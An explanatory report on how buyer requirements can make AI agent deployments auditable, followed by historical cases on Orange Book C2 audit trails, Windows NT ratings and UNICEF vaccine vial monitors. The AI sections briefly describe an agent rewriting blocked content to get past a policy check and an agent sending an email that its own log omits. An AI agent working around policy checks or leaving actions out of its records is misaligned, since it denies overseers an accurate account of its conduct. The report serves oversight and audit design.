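# Buyer requirements as a way to make AI agent deployments auditable

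## What makes an AI agent's work auditable, and how a buyer can demand it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to send emails, change files or make payments. Organisations that deploy agents make claims about them, such as that a person approves every outgoing message, that the system logs every action, or that the agent follows company policy. A deployment is auditable when an outsider can obtain the records needed to check such claims. The basic record is a log, which a system writes automatically as events happen. An audit trail is a log detailed enough to reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority.

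According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), most deployed agents leave too little evidence for anyone to establish with confidence what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. Customers are among those who can push vendors to do better, through buyer requirements, which are conditions set in a tender, contract or purchasing policy. Governments, health agencies and large companies have used them for decades to get record-keeping features from vendors, with mixed results, and can do the same with agents.

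### What each part of a deployment can record

A deployed agent has four main parts. The model reads and produces text, including requests to use tools, but changes nothing in the world on its own. The software that runs the model, called a harness, carries out those requests, returns the results to the model and, when configured to, waits for a person's confirmation. The tools connect the agent to mail servers, databases and payment systems. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and on whose behalf. In many designs, a separate program called the authorization server issues each permission as a grant, which is a token that specifies what its holder may do.

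The harness can record the user's instructions, the model's replies, each tool call with its details, and any confirmation a person clicked. This record is usually what people mean by "the agent's log". The authorization server can record who approved which grant, and when. The mail server or database that receives the agent's request can record what arrived and took effect. Configuration files list what the agent is able to do, but they are not evidence of what it did.

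Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a similar division. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and the tasks it delegates to other agents, outside services record what they executed, and shared identifiers link the entries. In one of their examples, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The traveller's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell whose agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund. They also want the records stored logically separate from the agent, because an agent that keeps its own records cannot give a third party proof that its operator can't later deny.

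Their text is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In July 2026 the IETF declined the exploratory session that Kühlewind (2026) had requested in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. A buyer who wants records divided this way has no finished standard to cite and must specify the division in the contract.

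Nian and colleagues single out retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as events that existing logs leave out. In one of their scenarios, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around one. They also make a formal point that matters to anyone writing a specification. If the log format has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule "this tool requires prior user approval", however many entries the log contains.

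In the same authors' tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave such things out.

### Auditable claims, and one email too many

Better records are of limited use if the statement they are meant to test is vague. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when four things are settled in advance:

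- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which must be obtainable and have named writers
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" can't be audited, whatever the logs contain, because it gives no criteria to check them against. This requirement comes from professional assurance work, where practitioners consider whether suitable criteria exist and whether they will be able to get the evidence before they accept a job.

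Zhao uses invented records to describe a firm whose document agent reads one folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

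The auditable version of the firm's statement is that every email the agent sent to an outside address with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the original because it ignores emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single batch. Three records provide evidence about it: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

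The claim is supported if every relevant email conformed and there is evidence that the records captured them all. It is contradicted if the records show even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The email labelled tx-19 met the policy. The authorization server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and hash match in all three records. But the March claim can be marked "supported" only if the gateway log is complete for the month and every other delivery in it matches a grant in the same way.

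For tx-23, the email sent to a press address, the agent's log holds a confirmation from the chat window under a user's account, but the server's log holds no grant. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The click in the chat window does not change that. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft standard by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) that an IETF working group has since adopted and replaced with its own version, treats such confirmations as insufficient. In the July text, Kasselman and colleagues require software to bind them to a grant from the authorization server. Whether the user meant to send the email remains unknown, and no log can establish it.

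For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving storage. The auditor therefore marks this email undecidable rather than a violation, because the grant may have existed, and reports the lost log as a separate fault.

The gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The log's signature is valid and its hashes verify. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an entry would break the links after it. Someone at the firm may have sent the fourth email from the agent's account, or the agent may have sent it by a route that its log misses, or the log may have lost the entry. None of the grants on the server fits this email. This email too remains undecidable until another record, such as an identifier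 for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

Zhao backs the example with a short proof that compares two versions of March. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because signatures protect only the entries that exist. It is therefore easier to contradict a claim than to support it. One authenticated email and a complete grant log can contradict a claim, but supporting it takes independent records that would expose any violation.

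The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them, and that the outside writers record accurately. If either assumption is relaxed, the auditor is worse off. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment.

In the example, the gateway and authorization server belong to other teams at the firm that runs the agent. But when a customer rents an agent that the vendor hosts, the vendor may run all three systems, and then none of the records is independent of the vendor. If the agent sends mail through the customer's own gateway, the customer already holds the gateway's record. It then needs access to the vendor's agent log, with an identifier in each entry that lets the two be matched.

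### Six measurement gaps

A measurement gap is something an overseer needs to know about an agent's conduct but cannot find in any available record. The March emails show most of the gaps that matter for purchasing.

1. Unrecorded actions. The fourth email came to light only because the gateway, which the agent does not control, kept its own list. An action that passes through no such point can vanish.

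2. Approvals not tied to the exact action. The click behind tx-23 shows that somebody confirmed something. The July text by Kasselman and colleagues sets minimum contents for an audit record, among them the action requested, but as Zhao points out of the draft's successor, the list omits details such as the recipient. A vendor could meet that minimum and leave this gap open.

3. Logs that are intact but incomplete. Integrity means that nobody has altered the recorded entries; completeness means that every relevant event was recorded in the first place. Vendors offer proof of integrity and buyers are apt to hear completeness. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

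4. Unclear model or tool version. The sample log entries in the email example carry a release number for the agent and nothing that identifies the underlying model or the version of the email tool. If the vendor swaps the model in mid-March, test results from February may describe a different product.

5. Records the buyer cannot obtain. In the example, the firm's identity and IT teams export their logs for the auditor. A customer of a hosted product has no such colleagues to ask, and has only the access that the contract gives it.

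6. Records nobody reads. The agent sent tx-23 on 6 March. The mismatch between the delivery log and the grant log existed from that moment, and it would have sat there indefinitely if no one had compared the two.

A vendor's engineers can close the gaps in the records of actions, approvals and versions, and can make those records complete. Access to the records depends on the contract terms. Reading them takes staff time, mostly the buyer's, which a specification can't provide.

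### From a requirement to a product

A purchase requirement reaches a product in stages and can fail at any of them. Suppose a public agency wants to buy the document agent.

Buyers first need a specification with clauses they can test. A testable clause names the event to be logged, the fields to be recorded and how the records are delivered. For example, it could require the product to record the recipient, attachment hash, grant and model version for each external email, and require that the agency receive those records within a day. Every bidder can say yes to a vague clause such as "The system shall keep comprehensive audit logs."

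Next, vendors bid, often answering with attestations, which are signed statements that a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. A self-attestation is one a vendor makes about itself with no outside check. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is neither vendor nor buyer, and it costs more. Zhao advises buyers to require vendors at this stage to put their claims in auditable form, say who writes each record, and say whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.

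Test scores deserve the same scepticism, because a buyer who sees only an overall score learns very little. On one benchmark for spotting agents with excessive permissions, a set of rules scores 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, while simply flagging every agent scores 0.601. The rules' scores range from 0.411 to 0.961 across the benchmark's six data sources, and on two of them the rules do slightly worse than flagging every agent.

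After the vendor delivers, the buyer decides whether to accept the product. In US federal purchasing, acceptance is the government's acknowledgment that what it received meets the contract's quality and quantity requirements. Under *46.501 General*, acceptance ordinarily follows the government's own quality checks. This is the natural place for an acceptance test, which the product must pass before the buyer accepts or pays for it. The agency could have the agent send a known set of emails and compare the agent's log with the gateway's. But much software is sold as a commercial product, and for those products the government relies on the contractor's existing quality assurance system, according to SamSearch's *FAR 46.102* (2026), a commercial summary of the federal policy. Unless the contract provides for a test of the logs, the vendor may be the only party that ever runs one.

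SamSearch notes in its guide to the acceptance rule that acceptance can trigger payment and limit the government's power to reject a defective product later. The buyer's leverage is therefore greatest just before it accepts the product. It regains some at renewal, which matters more for an agent than for a product that stays the same, because the vendor keeps changing the agent. An update in the second year can remove a log field that passed the acceptance test in the first. A buyer who repeats the test before renewing will notice the missing field.

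The last stage is the penalty. Any buyer can write damages or a right to terminate into a contract. The US government also has the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or a false record to support one, liable for a civil penalty plus three times the government's damages. The U.S. Code (2010) sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation, but the tripled damages can ruin a company. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3729*, which summarises the current text, "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government need not prove intent to defraud. A vendor that signs an attestation about its audit trail without checking it therefore takes a legal risk. A private company buying the same product cannot sue under the Act over its own losses.

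Buyer requirements differ from regulation, though the two get confused. A regulation, such as the EU AI Act's duty to build logging into high-risk systems, binds everyone in its scope, whoever the customer is, and a public authority enforces it. A buyer requirement binds only that buyer's vendors, and a vendor that dislikes it can decline the contract. It needs no new law and can be far more specific, but it ends with the contract. Whether it benefits other customers depends on what the vendor decides to sell them.

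### Does public buying change what private customers get?

There is one careful measurement of that kind of spillover, from a field far from software. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required green construction for their own municipal buildings. Most of these policies specified LEED, a private certification scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. The cities in the main comparison placed no such requirement on private developers, and the study examined whether those developers adopted LEED anyway.

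The data cover 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green policies tend to be larger, richer and greener to begin with, so comparing them directly with all other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel instead matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, which they used as a proxy for environmental preferences. They excluded the four largest cities, including Los Angeles, because there were no comparable cities to match them with.

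Adopting cities had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year the policy had been in force. The study reports this as a 30 percent increase, measured against an average of 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period. (NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a digest of an earlier version, gives the figure as "nearly twice as fast", which people still quote.) Cities that only bordered an adopter also gained, by about 12 percent. The result for neighbours is in some ways more persuasive, because a city hall that quietly favours green projects when it issues permits cannot do so in a neighbouring city.

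When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the change was positive but not statistically significant for adopters, and positive and significant for neighbours, a larger group. It is reasonable to conclude that the effect is real but still be unsure of its size.

They argue that the policies broke a deadlock. Developers had little reason to commit to LEED without trained architects and contractors, who had little reason to train without customers. A city's promise to buy gave both sides a reason to start. Consistent with this, adopting cities gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than the cities they were matched with, although that estimate is only marginally significant. If the policies had mainly raised awareness, their effect should have been stronger in greener cities, but it was not. The effect also did not shrink in big cities, which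 counts against the idea that public orders worked by lowering suppliers' prices.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their findings to markets where government is a small customer, where private buyers gain little directly, or where standards are already mature. Standards for agent logs are still immature, which favours a buyer who moves early, but the other two warnings seem to apply. Government accounted for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, and it very probably buys a much smaller share of AI agents. Certified buildings also command higher rents, whereas a good audit trail brings its owner no visible benefit until something goes wrong. Software has one advantage over buildings, because a vendor that has written a logging feature for one customer can give it to all the others at very little cost. However, the vendor can also keep the feature in a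 government edition or charge extra for it.

### Five questions for every case

The cases in the following sections come from government, medicine and business, and each of them answers the same five questions.

1. Would the vendor have built it anyway? A requirement that describes what vendors already sell changes nothing. Simcoe and Toffel had matched cities to compare with; for most software purchases there is only the vendor's earlier conduct and what its competitors did.

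2. Did the vendor build it? Some requirements end in a waiver, a missed deadline or a feature that exists only in the bid.

3. Did anyone check that it worked? Even the California study stops short here, since it counted registered buildings and did not measure how much energy they used.

4. Did anyone use the records? An audit trail that no one opens may still deter misconduct, but that is hard to show.

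5. Did other customers get it too? They may have received it as standard, paid extra for it, or never been offered it.

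## US defence purchasing and audit trails in operating systems, 1983 to 2000

An operating system controls a computer's files, users and programs, so it is the natural place to record who did what on the machine. During the 1970s the US Defense Department funded research contractors to build secure operating systems. Late in the decade it decided instead to publish security criteria, test commercial products against them, and rely on government demand to attract vendors. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) recalls that vendors disliked this less than the prospect of building to government specifications. Lipner reviewed the criteria while working for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and later became a security director at Microsoft, so his account partly reflects a vendor's view.

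### What class C2 required of an audit trail

The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in August 1983 and reissued them as a departmental standard in December 1985. The document, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, was meant to give manufacturers a standard for what to build into commercial products and to give buyers requirements for their specifications.

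The book defined seven classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Class D was for products that failed to qualify for a higher class. In the C classes, users decided who else could open their files. The B classes added labels such as "secret", which the system enforced regardless of users' wishes, and A1 added formal mathematical analysis of the design. C2 differed from C1 mainly in making individuals accountable. Each user had a unique identity, and the system could link recorded actions to it.

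For C2, the Department of Defense (1985) required that a system be able to record:

- every use of the login mechanism
- every opening of a file or start of a program
- every deletion of a file or other object
- the actions of operators, administrators and security officers
- "other security relevant events"

Each audit entry had to give the date and time, the user, the type of event, and whether it succeeded. Login entries also had to include the origin of the request, such as a terminal number, and entries about files had to include the file's name. The system had to protect the audit trail from modification, destruction and unauthorised reading. Testing had to include a search for obvious flaws that would let an unauthorised person reach the audit data, and the vendor's manual had to explain how to examine the records.

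This is a good specification because a tester can open one file, delete another, and look for two entries with the right fields. The exception is the last item on the list, which the evaluators and vendors argued over for years. A March 1988 entry in their shared online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Forum members also debated whether a system had to audit the channels programs use to pass messages to each other, and how far it should audit operators with physical access to the machine.

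The C2 clause covers only what the system can record. The Orange Book treats selective recording as necessary to limit the expense of auditing, so a customer could turn off most of the recording without affecting the product's rating.

### The 1987 policy and the vendors' response

The National Computer Security Center, the unit of the National Security Agency (NSA) that ran the evaluations, expected vendors to earn a C2 rating quickly and then move up to the B classes, but few did. Lipner counts ten evaluations, at all levels, that the Center completed from 1984 to 1987. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consulting firm instead of continuing to market it.

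The government then tried to create demand for C2 under the slogan "C2 by '92". NTISSC, the federal committee for information systems security, issued the formal policy behind the slogan, the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, on 15 July 1987. It gave executive branch departments and agencies, along with their contractors, five years to provide C2-level protection, including "maintenance of audit trails". The requirement applied wherever people with different access rights shared a system holding classified or sensitive unclassified information. The policy therefore covered any department with sensitive data, although Lipner describes it as covering national security information. It placed no duty on vendors as sellers, and it only encouraged private companies to adopt the same protection.

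An agency's own approving authority could grant an exception if C2 protection was too expensive, technically unsound or likely to delay operations, after writing down the reasons and the alternative measures. The agency's head was supposed to keep working towards removing the need for the exception. NTISSC did not require the agency to send the paperwork to anyone outside. The policy also required agencies to provide C2 protection, but not necessarily by using products with a C2 rating. Similarly, under the Department of the Navy's *Controlled Access Protection*, the department's systems should have the C2 features, including auditing, with as much assurance that the features worked as the local risk called for.

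Vendors responded, but late. The Center completed 20 evaluations from 1988 to 1992, only six in the deadline year, and annual completions peaked at 17 in 1994. In an article published in July 1992, the month of the deadline, Chokhani (1992) counted 16 products on the government's Evaluated Products List and 30 more in the queue. Lipner reads the growth as a sign that the initiative worked. The timing fits that reading, allowing for slow evaluations, but the totals include repeat evaluations of new versions and some database and network products. Of the 76 evaluations completed by 1998, 32 were at C2 and 28 at B1.

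Other vendors avoided NCSC evaluation. The bibliography of the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists a December 1989 *Federal Computer Week* story headlined "Vendors skirt NCSC evaluations". The subtitle gave the length and cost of the process as the reason.

### Why ratings came late

An evaluation was a detailed third-party assessment. As Chokhani describes it, two or three evaluators first visited the vendor and judged whether the planned architecture could reach the target class. While the vendor designed and wrote the product, a team of three to five advised on how to interpret the criteria. The vendor then trained five to eight evaluators, who read all the documentation and wrote a report, typically 100 to 200 pages long, that covered each requirement. A board of experts questioned the evaluators on the report. Finally, the team ran the vendor's tests and its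 own, and the vendor fixed any security faults before the Center awarded the rating.

By about 1996 the National Computer Security Center had reorganised the evaluation process around a short preliminary review. According to the Center's *Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a C2 or B1 evaluation should then take about a year from that review, which would ideally happen eight months before the product's release. Even on schedule, the rating would arrive about four months after release. Earlier evaluations had taken longer because vendors were still repairing their documentation and tests during them.

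The Center charged no fee for evaluations, but vendors paid for travel, evaluator training, the time their developers spent answering questions, and any missing features, tests and documents. Chokhani estimated that developing a trusted product took at least ten times the time and resources needed to evaluate it. Some of the vendors' spending did not improve the product. The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more, and Lipner says vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

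Late ratings were so damaging because each rating applied to one software release on specified hardware. Even a minor revision with no effect on security needed a new evaluation. In 1987 the Center introduced a shortcut for the lower classes, in which the vendor's own trained analysts assessed each change and reran the tests. Vendors therefore did much of the checking themselves, as federal contractors do under today's signed attestations, but a government board still heard the analysts' case before the Center rated the new version.

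An agency that wanted to run exactly what the Center had evaluated had to keep using the same software version and hardware. Digital's *OpenVMS Guide to System Security* reports a C2 rating for version 6.1 of the OpenVMS operating system. After HP took over the product, administrators using the checklist in its edition of the manual still had to check whether they had made a full installation of version 6.1, used only hardware listed in the evaluation report for version 6.0, and left out several networking products.

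### IBM's RACF and Microsoft's Windows NT

IBM's RACF was an add-on that controlled access to files on the company's mainframes. A May 1982 draft of the criteria named it as an example of a product that should reach C2, but it was rated C1 in 1984. Lipner recalls that it fell short because of a C2 rule unrelated to auditing, which required that new files contain no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the storage would slow the system too much. ACF2, a competing product, included the control and received a C2 at about the same time. IBM had helped to shape the programme and knew the rule, but accepted the lower rating.

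Microsoft sought a C2 rating for Windows NT. The NSA rated version 3.5 on 31 July 1995, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), although Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* gives June. Microsoft had already released its successor, NT 3.51, on 30 May, according to Wikipedia's *Windows NT 3.51*. Before the rating, the Defense Department had bought close to 100,000 copies of NT, and the users included 1,400 people on a top-secret network serving the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

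The rated configuration also differed from an ordinary office computer. The evaluation left out networking, and the Compaq machines used for it had their floppy drives disabled. Disabling the drives mattered because starting a computer from a floppy disk could bypass NT's audit trail. At a conference that spring, a consultant started an NT computer this way and used commercial utilities to read, copy and delete protected files without leaving a trace. NT was not running, so it recorded nothing, and there was no independent record to show the gap.

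A contractor paid by the Defense Information Systems Agency to study the floppy problem reported in June 1995 that it made NT "incapable" of providing the C2 features for login, access control and audit protection. The agency's chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, had not heard of that finding and approved NT for a network of 6,500 nodes. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," she told the reporter. Several critics in the Route Fifty story worked with companies that sold hardware to block the attack, but Microsoft's head of certification agreed that a smart user could get around NT's protections. Microsoft considered the floppy drives the responsibility of administrators, who could lock or remove them, but industry experts said people rarely did so.

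The next rating took longer. In October 1998 Microsoft expected NT 4.0 to finish evaluation by January. The government announced the C2 rating on 2 December 1999, and this time the rating covered networked use (Microsoft, *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*, 1999). Microsoft (1999) publicised the result four days later, when it was already listing Windows 2000 among the products that had passed a separate check of their cryptography.

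Agencies had meanwhile bought NT 3.51 and 4.0 in large numbers. Ed Curry, an engineer who had worked on the NT 3.5 evaluation, complained to the Defense Secretary in 1998 that the government had acquired possibly millions of unrated copies. Curry had a stake in the dispute, since his firm had lost its contract with Microsoft and then closed. Microsoft denied his charges of fraud but agreed that 3.5 was the only version with a C2 rating. More importantly, Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998) reports that defence buyers had no formal obligation to choose certified products, because the department's directive only encouraged it. The Navy's guidance called C2 certification desirable but made the unrated NT 4.0 the service's standard operating system.

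Some buyers may have believed they were getting a rated product. A Microsoft web page discussed NT 4.0 and then said that Windows NT "has been certified at the C2 level by the U.S. government". Route Fifty's *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers* (1998) reports that Microsoft called this bad wording and deleted the claim. The National Computer Security Center had warned that many unevaluated products had a rating in their names or were described as "designed to meet" one.

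These purchases seem inconsistent with Lipner's statement that nearly every commercial operating system available to government customers had been through a C2 evaluation. His statement may be true of the large established vendors, most of which submitted their standard products for evaluation. It is true of Windows NT only if a rating for one version applied to all later versions, and under the Center's rules it did not.

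### Did the programme make audit functions standard?

Lipner's overall verdict is negative. He argues that government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes the Orange Book demanded. This fits well with Simcoe and Toffel's warning about markets where government is a small customer. Lipner is more positive about the C2 rating. Most major vendors sought it, and the features it required are now common, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

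Other accounts are more favourable. The 1991 study of computer security published by the National Academies credits the Orange Book with largely prompting a series of efforts to strengthen Unix, a family of operating systems from many vendors, though it expected many customers to go on choosing freedom over safety. The best evidence on auditing comes from the National Computer Security Center, which observed in about 1996 that unevaluated Unix products generally lacked several features needed for any rating above D, "including sufficient auditing". The Center had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, Unix vendors who skipped evaluation were mostly still not building adequate audit trails thirteen years after the criteria appeared. The programme probably got audit functions built sooner than the market would have, but the same observation shows that the benefit did not spread to the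 customers of vendors who never sought a rating.

Most vendors that sought a security evaluation submitted the same operating system they sold to everyone, so other customers, such as banks and universities, benefited from audit functions they hadn't asked for. The B-class controls never spread in this way because commercial customers had no use for them.

There is much less evidence that anyone read the audit trails. Lipner counts ratings, not logs examined, and he lists "discretionary security features that were never used by customers" among the programme's wasted efforts. If an agency had left its audit functions switched off, as some drug laboratories later did, the product's rating would not have changed. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* explains that the government evaluated products, while each site was responsible for certifying its own installation.

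### The Common Criteria

The Center evaluated only American vendors' products, so other governments set up their own schemes. Many countries adopted a European set of criteria, and a vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its product evaluated twice. Negotiations on a single scheme began in the early 1990s and led to the Common Criteria, whose first version appeared in January 1996. By Lipner's account, governments signed it in 1999 to replace both the Orange Book and the European criteria. By 2015, 17 countries were evaluating products under it and another nine accepted the results.

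Under the Common Criteria, buyers could specify a profile, a set of requirements for one kind of product, instead of choosing from seven fixed classes. Evaluation was still slow, however, and early evaluations needed as much design documentation as before. From the late 1990s, independent researchers looking for security flaws showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning the process, and they eventually replaced detailed design reviews with narrowly specified features, each with tests to show that it works. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been central to the Orange Book programme, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

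## UNICEF tenders and heat monitors on vaccine vials

According to Lipner, the US government was too small a customer to change how vendors built operating systems. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has a far stronger position in the market for children's vaccines. Gilchrist (2009) found in *Pull Mechanisms for Value-Added Technologies for Vaccines* that UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which buys for countries in the Americas, together bought vaccines for more than 70 percent of children born in developing countries. In 1996 UNICEF used its position to make manufacturers of oral polio vaccine put a heat-sensitive label, called a vaccine vial monitor, on their vials. The monitor is a very simple log that records only accumulated heat, and anyone who picks up the vial can read it.

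### How the label works

Most childhood vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C from the factory to the clinic, in the cold rooms, refrigerated trucks and insulated boxes known as the cold chain. Heat weakens a vaccine without visibly changing it. Kartoglu and Milstien (2014), in *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain*, point out that when the World Health Organization (WHO) was setting up its childhood immunisation programme, staff could not tell whether a vial had spoiled on a journey that might have lasted years. A thermometer in the clinic's refrigerator shows only the current temperature there, not whether a vial got too warm earlier in a truck. WHO at first relied on heat-sensitive cards attached to shipping cartons, but a card couldn't show each vial's exposure to heat after someone unpacked the carton.

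The monitor is a printed ring with a square of heat-sensitive material inside it. The square starts out light and darkens irreversibly, faster at higher temperatures. If the square is lighter than the ring and the expiry date has not passed, the health worker can use the vaccine. Once the square is at least as dark as the ring, the worker must throw the vial away.

Some vaccines tolerate much more heat than others, so WHO assigns each manufacturer's vaccine to one of four categories. Their names give the number of days the label lasts at 37 °C. A 2001 meeting report on TechNet-21, a forum for people who manage vaccine supplies, lists these times to the discard point:

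| Monitor | At 37 °C | At 25 °C | At 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day (e.g. hepatitis B, tetanus) | 30 days | 193 days | more than 18 months |
| 14-day | 14 days | 90 days | more than 18 months |
| 7-day | 7 days | 45 days | more than 18 months |
| 2-day (oral polio) | 2 days | not given | 140 days |

A vial with a seven-day monitor might spend two days at 37 °C in a truck and then 15 days at 25 °C in a storeroom. The time in the truck uses up two of the seven days the monitor would last at 37 °C, and the time in the storeroom uses up 15 of the 45 days it would last at 25 °C. Together they use about 62 percent of its life. The vaccine is still usable, and the monitor has another 17 days left at 25 °C, or fewer than three at 37 °C. In a refrigerator at 5 °C, it would hardly change. If the monitor follows the Arrhenius equation, the standard formula for how temperature affects the speed of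 a chemical reaction, the times for 37 and 25 °C imply that a new one would last nearly four years at 5 °C.

The label's reading is evidence about the vaccine only if the label and the vaccine deteriorate at matching rates. Dianne Phillips of South Africa's health department asked pharmacists in her training sessions, "Does it measure the journey or the passenger?" It measures the journey, meaning the vial's exposure to heat, so WHO and the manufacturers need laboratory data to infer the vaccine's potency from the reading.

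The monitor also does not detect freezing, which can ruin vaccines such as tetanus and hepatitis B. Kartoglu and Milstien cite a review of studies that followed vaccines through every stage of distribution, in which 75 to 100 percent of shipments were exposed to freezing temperatures. Not all of those vaccines froze, but the monitor on a vial that did could still show no problem.

### From a request to a requirement

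WHO first considered a label for individual vials in 1979. PATH, a non-profit health organisation, developed prototypes under licence from Allied Chemical Corporation, which were tried in ten countries between 1982 and 1985. Further trials in five countries from 1987 to 1990 went well. But WHO chose oral polio vaccine as the first product to carry the label, which reacted too slowly for a vaccine that heat damages so quickly. PATH and WHO started again with another technology, made by a company later called Temptime.

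That label passed its trials, but persuading the vaccine makers took another five years. According to Gilchrist, the campaign to eradicate polio by 2000 helped a great deal, because nobody wanted to delay it. Manufacturers were also making hundreds of millions of doses of this vaccine, so a special production step was easier to accept, and they probably thought they were agreeing to a single exception. UNICEF included the monitor in its 1996 polio tender. According to *Making use of Vaccine Vial Monitors*, a WHO guide from 2000, all of UNICEF's oral polio vaccine had carried the monitor since 1997.

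The extension to other vaccines shows how much the wording of a tender can matter. Manufacturers received specifications for all the vaccines in August 1999, and UNICEF requested monitors in that year's tender round. Two companies offered them in the 2000 round. UNICEF then required monitors in its tender for 2001 to 2003, and "a number of manufacturers" offered to comply, as Shanelle Hall of its Supply Division told the 2001 meeting. Hall also said that implementing the requirement was proving harder than expected and had no timeline yet.

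Some companies moved quickly. In 2002 a contributor to TechNet-21's *Use of VVMs on all vaccines* announced that LG Chemical had complied in full. Others did not, and UNICEF kept buying some vaccines without monitors because it had no other source. Eight years after the requirement took effect, Gilchrist named Sanofi Pasteur as a major manufacturer that still had not put monitors on all its vaccines in the basic childhood programme.

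WHO added a second form of pressure in 2012 by making the monitor a "critical characteristic" for prequalification, the assessment that clears a vaccine for purchase by UN agencies. According to a presentation to vaccine manufacturers by Zebra (2023), which sells the labels, this means WHO can take advice from a standing committee and then refuse to evaluate a vaccine that lacks the monitor. The requirement therefore applied before a manufacturer could bid. WHO's *Temperature Monitoring Devices* (2025) reports that by September 2025 suppliers were routinely attaching monitors to all vaccines that UNICEF supplied, either the ordinary kind or one combined with a second heat indicator.

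WHO and UNICEF also issued two non-binding joint policy statements, aimed mainly at the people who buy and use vaccines. In the 1999 statement, as Kartoglu and Milstien summarise it, the agencies asked governments to consider letting health workers take vaccines out of the cold chain where that made sense, such as on home visits or in hard-to-reach places. In the 2007 statement, they urged governments, donors and charities to make monitors a minimum requirement in their own vaccine purchases.

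### What manufacturers objected to

At a WHO meeting in 2002, manufacturers raised concerns about putting monitors on every vaccine. They said there were no data linking the monitor to potency for all vaccines, complained of a high rate of false readings, and questioned the value of a heat monitor on vaccines that tolerate heat well. They would also need new equipment, a separate labelling system for part of their production, and separate stocks for buyers who wanted monitors and buyers who didn't. If demand from UNICEF fell short, or an epidemic broke out elsewhere, they might not be able to switch doses from one group of buyers to the other.

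They also asked who would be liable if a shipment's monitors showed heat damage. Before the monitor, a manufacturer and a buyer could argue indefinitely about where a weak batch had gone wrong. A darkened square would show that heat had reached the vial, but not whether the manufacturer, the airline or the buyer's warehouse was to blame.

Gilchrist reports that PATH and WHO had done the validation work without first asking national regulators what evidence they would want, so manufacturers didn't know whether they could change their labels or what they would have to prove. Manufacturers were used to taking instructions from regulators, and a request that came only from a customer seemed less serious.

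Only one company made the label. Vaccine manufacturers feared that they would have no say over its price or terms, and WHO representatives still described Temptime as the sole producer in 2008, according to Pharmacy Times' *Vaccine Vial Monitor Systems Critical in Polio Eradication Effort*. Gilchrist thinks the monopoly also helped, because there were no rival labels to argue over.

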